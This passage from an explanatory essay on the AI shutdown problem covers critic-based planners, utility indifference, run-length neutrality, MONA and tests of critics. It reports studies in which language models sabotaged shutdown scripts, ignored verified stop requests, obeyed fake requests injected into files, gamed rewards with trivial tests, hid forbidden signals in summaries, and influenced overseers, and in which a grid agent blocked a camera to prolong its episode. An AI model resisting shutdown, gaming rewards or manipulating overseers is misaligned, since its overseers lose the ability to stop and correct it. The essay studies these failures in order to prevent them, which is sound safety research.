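The costs are never negative, and Kwon and colleagues set the future cost after an episode's last step to zero. If switching off ended the episode, an accurate critic would predict no cost beyond the immediate cost of switching off. Any bias in this critic would therefore favor ending the episode, although the agent could still have learned to prefer long episodes for the reward. The agent has no shutdown action, and it doesn't plan, since it uses its world model only during training.

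In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models that drive a simulated car or shop online. Designers define a failure margin, which measures how far the agent is from an unacceptable outcome. For a shopping assistant, it could be the user's bank balance minus a month's living costs. A trained critic predicts the smallest margin the agent will reach if it does its best to avoid failure. If the margin is going to be 300, then 100, then 50, the critic should output 50. If the output is negative, a fallback policy replaces the agent's action with a safer one.

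Of the systems described here, this one most resembles a hardwired cost with a critic, and its formula avoids one source of survival bias. When an agent sums its costs, adding a constant to every step can reverse its preference about shutdown. Here the formula takes a minimum, which the constant changes by the same amount however long the run is. Running for longer also can't raise the minimum, since it only adds chances for a smaller margin. But what happens after a shutdown still matters, because doing nothing can be dangerous, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle at high speed. Pandya and colleagues built the fallback policy for this reason. If an operator's stop command passed through such a guardrail, the guardrail might replace it with steering, which could be right on a motorway but wrong in a car park. Their driving and shopping tests don't address this case.

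The closest published case to a shutdown test of such agents is in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, where a simulated child sometimes switched off its mother. The child then collected its own reward without interruption, so its behaviour is closer to acting on a correct forecast than to misgeneralisation.

### Does a preference model favour self-preservation?

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a preference model learns to give a higher score to the answer they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The preference model is a learned cost with its sign reversed, and it could give higher scores to answers in which an assistant objects to being switched off.

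The evidence usually cited for this is a set of questionnaire tests that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, and that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. Both findings are about what the trained assistant says. Training could have had this effect even if the preference model did not reward self-preservation. For instance, the preference model might have given higher scores to confident first-person answers, and an assistant that learned to write that way might also express more wishes about its own future. To find out whether the preference model rewards self-preservation, researchers would have to give it pairs of answers that differ only in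 their attitude to shutdown and compare the scores.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether language models would interfere with their own shutdown. A model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script that shut the model down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in the first round, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

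The later and larger study covered thirteen models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. Adding one to the user's message lowered this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate dropped to 2%. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Palisade Research varied both the wording and the placement of the instruction, which may explain the difference. Chin adds that models resisted more when told they would never run again. Palisade has since repeated the test with a language model controlling a robot. Resistance again fell when the model was instructed to allow shutdown, but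 it didn't disappear in simulated trials.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since they asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in its own version of the test, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
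|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, and told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure, so the 93% failure rate in the first row includes harmless steps such as submitting answers early. o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The last row is the most informative, because a model with survival as a goal in itself would have had the same reason to resist after finishing the task. The result fits survival as an instrumental goal that ends with the task, though the team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini's reasoning often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle,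 so the model may not have treated the threat as real.

A commenter on the post objected that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that a model assigns no value to avoiding shutdown, since it may just give the instruction more weight. The objection is fair for the third and fourth rows but weaker for the last, where nobody had told the models that shutdown took priority.

Thorstad argues that we can learn little about catastrophic risk from Palisade's results. The models could do no serious harm in the test, it was a single study of a single task, most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4, and better instructions removed the problem in Google DeepMind's version. His point about a single task is now somewhat weaker, because *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on 150 tasks,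 50 each from collections of software bugs, command-line tasks and real conversations with developers. Seven recent models had to respond to six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the software bugs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. The next table shows the command-line tasks with and without the signature check. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped because of a fake request hidden in a file it was reading.

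| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. But some models carried on even after confirming the signature, so caution doesn't explain every case. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

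The reasons that models gave were mostly doubts about the request or a wish to finish the task, though on the software bugs they gave no reason for about half of their failures to stop. Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons don't establish motives, and the differences between requests are better evidence. With the signature check available, models on all three collections failed to stop least often when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their work. Carrying on would then have no further purpose, so this also suggests that the models resisted mainly for the sake of the task.

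### Why these tests can't identify a learned cost as the cause

An engineer could inspect the critic's output in LeCun's design, but the language models in the shutdown tests have no such output to inspect. They produce answers word by word and don't search for the plan that a separate critic scores best. If a preference model was used, it was used during training. The trained assistant's behaviour is weak evidence of what the preference model scored highly, because a policy and the model that trained it can learn different things, as happened in CoinRun.

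Several other parts of training could produce resistance. A language model first learns to continue human writing, which contains many characters who don't want to die and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems may be responsible, because it rewards models for correct answers and so may teach them to work around obstacles. A program can check many of those answers, so the tendency could come from a handwritten reward, with no learned cost involved.

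## How can a critic be trained and tested so that it does not favour survival?

The smallest changes alter only how the critic learns. Designers can choose the cost of each off state deliberately, but if they set it too low, the agent shuts itself down at once, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes as fairly safe but not very useful. They can run every training episode for a fixed number of steps so that the agent cannot change its length, although the critic then learns nothing about being off. They can also use interruption-neutral updates such as Safe-Sarsa. As Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, these only ensure that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent may still misgeneralise and resist shutdown later.

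The other remedies change what the planner minimises, how far ahead it looks, or whether there is a planner at all.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which adds a correcting payment to the agent's goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) states the principle: an agent that shuts down should receive whatever reward it would have expected, by its own estimate, if it had not shut down. With costs, the payment is an amount subtracted from the cost of being off:

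payment = predicted future cost if off − predicted future cost if running

Suppose the critic predicts a future cost of 8 if the warehouse robot is off and 3 if it is running. The program subtracts 5 from the cost of being off, so both states now have a predicted cost of 3. Disabling the off switch would add a cost of 2 without reducing the predicted future cost, so the planner leaves the switch alone.

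The payment is calculated from the critic's own predictions, so it cancels the difference of 5 whether that difference is an accurate forecast or an error like critic B's about the charger. A payment calculated from recorded hardwired costs would cancel only the accurate part. At the charger the true difference is 0, so that payment would be 0 and the mistaken preference would remain. The program also has to recognise which shutdowns people have ordered, because if it made the payment for a dead battery too, the robot would lose much of its reason to recharge.

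*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* identifies a gap in the simplest version, which sets the reward for shutdown equal to what the agent would expect from carrying on once it has reached the off button. Suppose a robot can drive to the loading dock through the main aisle, where a technician is waiting to stop it, or through a back corridor. If nobody stopped it, the aisle would cost 6 in total and the corridor 5. The shutdown reward makes being stopped in the aisle cost 6 as well, so the robot takes the corridor and never reaches the technician. If the corridor cost 7, the robot would take the aisle and accept the shutdown. Whether the technician can stop the robot therefore depends on which route has the lower cost. The paper suggests setting the reward for shutdown equal to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. Being stopped in the aisle would then cost 5, the same as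 taking the corridor, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the corridor.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Thornley and colleagues, citing work from 2015, say that it would act as if shutdown were impossible. If the cable to the robot's switch worked loose, the planner wouldn't accept a cost of even 0.1 to have it repaired. *Human Control* (2023) notes that an indifferent agent may also build subagents that don't obey shutdown instructions, because it doesn't prepare for such instructions. The paper proves that utility indifference can make an agent follow shutdown instructions, but only in a weak sense and under strong assumptions, including that the person stays vigilant and can still shut down every subagent.

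### Removing the preference between long and short runs

A compensating term must make running and being off exactly equal in value to the agent. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that this balance is fragile if the agent can rank all its options. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long one, slightly improving the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the short run gives it a reason to seek shutdown. He proposes training agents that don't rank runs of different lengths against each other, an idea he first set out in the forum post *The Shutdown Problem*.

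Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until someone shuts the agent down. He compares this to a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, though she would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Her preferences can't be represented by giving each flavour one number. Pistachio and plain mint would need the same number and mint with chips a higher one, but then she would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. A critic that gives each state one number can't represent such preferences either.

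One might worry that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that in the real world an agent never chooses a length outright. Its actions only make some lengths more likely than others. He gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Chance of being stopped late | Expected paperclips |
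|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer whenever the shutdown comes, and the only advantage is that a late shutdown becomes more likely. An agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown has no reason to give up a paperclip for that advantage, so it allows the shutdown.

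The proof needs some further conditions. The agent must be unwilling to accept a worse result in order to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, and it must never choose an option when it prefers another available one. Resisting shutdown must also give a worse result than allowing it for at least one run length, and a better result for none. This last condition is the hardest to guarantee in a warehouse. If taking the back corridor is no worse for the robot, or lets it collect a parcel on the way, then the robot gives up nothing for a longer run by avoiding the technician, and the theorem doesn't apply.

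LeCun's planner always picks the plan with the lowest cost, so it wouldn't choose at random. It could still use the idea if it compared plans separately for each possible shutdown time, then added up the results with weights that don't depend on the plan. Thornley derives a condition of this form for choices under uncertainty. In the switch example, disabling the switch adds 2 to the cost whether the shutdown comes at the first step or the fifth. The critic's error of 5 about being off now affects both plans equally and cancels, so the planner leaves the switch alone. An accurate forecast of the cost of being off would also cancel. The world model would have to simulate a shutdown even after the robot had disabled its switch, and that state may not be in its training data.

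### Experiments on run length

Researchers have so far tested the proposal by training the agent's policy directly. The agent plays several rounds in the same small grid, which contains coins and a button that delays the end of the round. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could have collected at the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, it earns 0.9 times the usual reward if it chooses the long one again and 1.11 times if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and collect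 as many coins as it can.

Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. In the first tests, the researchers trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality, compared with 0.94 and 0.20 for the others. The calculation of m didn't have to be exact. When the researchers left it out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even if one length offered ten times as much as the other.

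These agents learned in a single grid and used a table instead of a neural network. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations.

| Agent | Reward in training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
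|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO | New | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C | New | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model | New | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the other agents in the training grids but less useful in the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the other agents from overfitting.

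They then gave the language models 100 scenarios with a chance to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The alternative kept the oversight and offered more reward for any given length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but a model that was neutral in the way Thornley's proof requires would never have influenced the overseer. Since 47% is close to half, the model may just have learned to pick at random between two kinds of answer. Cullen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether agents trained this way have the property that Thornley derives for uncertain situations.

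Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't reflect the reward a model loses by being neutral about how long it runs. In one multiple-choice scenario, the model can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the button and collect one worth 4 in a long run. The ordinary model always gets 4. A perfectly neutral model chooses each length half the time and averages 3, but both have a usefulness of 1.00, because each does as well as possible for the length it chose. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral model would average 51 and still have a perfect score. Thornley and colleagues chose this definition because an agent that always took the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in practice. He compares his agents to a person who is certain that she can't affect when she dies, but can still work hard in the meantime.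 In the warehouse, such a robot would deliver its parcels, but if an empty battery counted as a shutdown, it wouldn't make a detour to the charger just to run for longer.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need this treatment. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. LeCun's critic could learn this only if its input included the request and the hardwired cost rose after the robot ignored a request.

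### Short-sighted training with human approval

An agent that considers only its next step has no reason to avoid a shutdown for the sake of what comes later. It would also be a poor planner, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with long-sighted human judgement. Instead of its whole future reward, a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward for this step + approval for this step

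The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training reinforces only steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In LeCun's design, the overseer's approval would replace the critic. Disabling the off switch still adds 2 to the robot's cost now, but the later reduction of 5 counts only if the overseer gives the robot credit for it, and she has no reason to. The method works whether the forecast of that reduction is accurate or mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval for its present step, for example by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

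One of the three experiments in the MONA paper resembles the survival problem, although it doesn't involve shutdown. An agent in a grid has to push boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. With two boxes, it can earn more by using one to block the camera, which keeps the episode going, and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that looked many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

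The other two experiments used a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

The last experiment is the most relevant to a critic. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The researchers then replaced the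 overseer's approval with the result a second, frozen model got from each summary. The hidden signals came back, even though training was still short-sighted. LeCun's critic also learns from recorded results, so adding it to a short-sighted agent could bring back the problem that MONA is meant to remove. A model that stands in for the overseer would have to learn from judgements people make before the results are known.

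MONA agents can't easily learn good strategies that people don't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think the risks are too limited to justify this loss. MONA also doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. If one step of the robot's plan were "spend the afternoon in the back corridor", the whole escape could happen within that step, so designers have to keep each step small enough for people to judge.

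### Planning further ahead, or without a critic

The camera experiment complicates the case for a longer planning horizon. In the switch example, looking further ahead made the robot safer because its planner relied more on the hardwired cost and less on a mistaken critic. Farquhar and colleagues found that looking further ahead made agents more likely to block the camera, because the handwritten reward was wrong and a longer horizon let them exploit it. Designers who trust the hardwired cost more than the critic can therefore use a longer horizon to reduce the effect of misgeneralisation. But if the hardwired cost itself favours staying on, a longer horizon gives the robot more reason to avoid shutdown.

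A shorter horizon is safer, but it can be too short for the agent to do its task well. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. In the grid, agents still pushed in one box and left the camera alone over a range of horizons, but designers of a real system would have to find that range without knowing in advance what the harmful strategy looked like.

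Removing the critic prevents it from misgeneralising, but makes the agent short-sighted, as described earlier. It also leaves any reason to survive that the hardwired cost provides within the horizon. A related idea is a shutdown timer, which gives the agent a goal that counts only what happens before a deadline, so the agent gains nothing by running past it. Thornley and colleagues doubt that any deadline is both late enough for useful work and early enough to be safe. The end of a shift might work for a warehouse robot, but a technician may need to stop the robot mid-shift.

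### A predictor that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the largest change, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. One part, a world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions with probabilities. Both are supposed to track their own uncertainty.

Like a Scientist AI, LeCun's critic only makes predictions, but a planner chooses actions to minimise the cost it predicts. If a Scientist AI wrongly predicted that switching off a robot at its charger would lead to a high cost, the prediction might mislead whoever read it, but the system itself wouldn't drive the robot away from a technician.

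A prediction can still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't affect anything. They also suggest keeping its training objective independent of its interactions with the real world. Critic B's training lacked this independence, because its false prediction led to an escape that seemed to confirm the prediction.

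Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make the system both safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training objective. This is a research plan, and the argument depends on how close a real network gets to that solution. A warehouse would also still need something to move the parcels. One use they foresee is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. That agent could still have a critic that favours survival, and the guardrail would stop it from avoiding a technician only if the guardrail's designers had counted that as a harm.

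### Testing the critic with pairs of states

Designers who keep a critic can test it without waiting for a robot to run away, because the critic predicts a cost for any state they input.

1. Take a recorded state and make two copies. In one, schedule a shutdown in ten steps' time, and leave everything else the same.
2. Make sure that the hardwired cost is equal for both copies, including after the scheduled time. A robot at its charger on a night without parcels would qualify.
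3. Subtract the critic's output for the copy without the shutdown from its output for the copy with it. A positive difference means that the critic favours staying on.
4. Repeat the comparison with a harmless change to the schedule, such as dimming the lights, in case the critic reacts to any unusual entry.

If the future hardwired costs aren't equal, designers can still use the pair to measure the critic's error by subtracting the actual difference from the difference the critic predicts.

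Farquhar and colleagues made a similar comparison in the loan experiment by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that nationality was influencing their decisions, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues suggest drawing the pairs from every part of an episode, because the failure rate varied with timing. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 21.6% of tests near the start of a recording and 2.9% near the end. On the software bugs, the average for all models rose from 0.3% to 1.2%. Both studies measured how an agent behaved, whereas the paired test examines the critic's output directly.

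Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designers test 200 pairs and find a mean difference of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error, which measures how far the mean might be off by chance, is 1.0/√200, or about 0.07. The mean is more than five times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the planner uses the critic once, at a horizon of 5 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept up to 0.4 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.24 in extra hardwired cost to stay on. If it adds the critic's output at all five steps without discounting, as LeCun's planner does, it would accept up to 2.

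The average can hide rare but dangerous cases. For the planner that uses the critic once, disabling the off switch at a cost of 2 is worthwhile when the difference exceeds about 3.4. If the differences follow a bell curve, this happens in roughly 1 pair in 700, and a random set of 200 pairs would contain no such case about three times out of four. The planner's search may still find one of these states. Designers could run a similar search for the pairs with the largest differences.

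Even a thorough search covers only the kinds of state that designers think to include. A critic that treats shutdown correctly at every charger may be wrong about a robot switched off in a lift. The critic may also have no input for scheduled shutdowns, in which case it receives the same input for both copies and the difference is always zero. It could still favour survival through something that usually accompanies a shutdown, such as a technician nearby. Some pairs should therefore vary the technician's distance from the robot instead of the schedule.

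The test can also miss a fault in the world model, because it uses recorded states, while the planner gives the critic predicted ones. If the world model wrongly predicts an empty battery after a shutdown, as in the earlier example, even a good critic will favour staying on. Designers can check for this by having the world model predict what follows from each copy and having the critic score those predictions too.

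Finally, pairs with equal hardwired cost leave out every case in which shutdown raises that cost. A critic could predict equal costs within each of the 200 pairs and still correctly predict a cost of 10 when a technician is about to switch the robot off in a busy aisle. The planner would then accept some other cost to get away from her. Retraining the critic wouldn't help, but moving the robot to a storage room after switching it off might.
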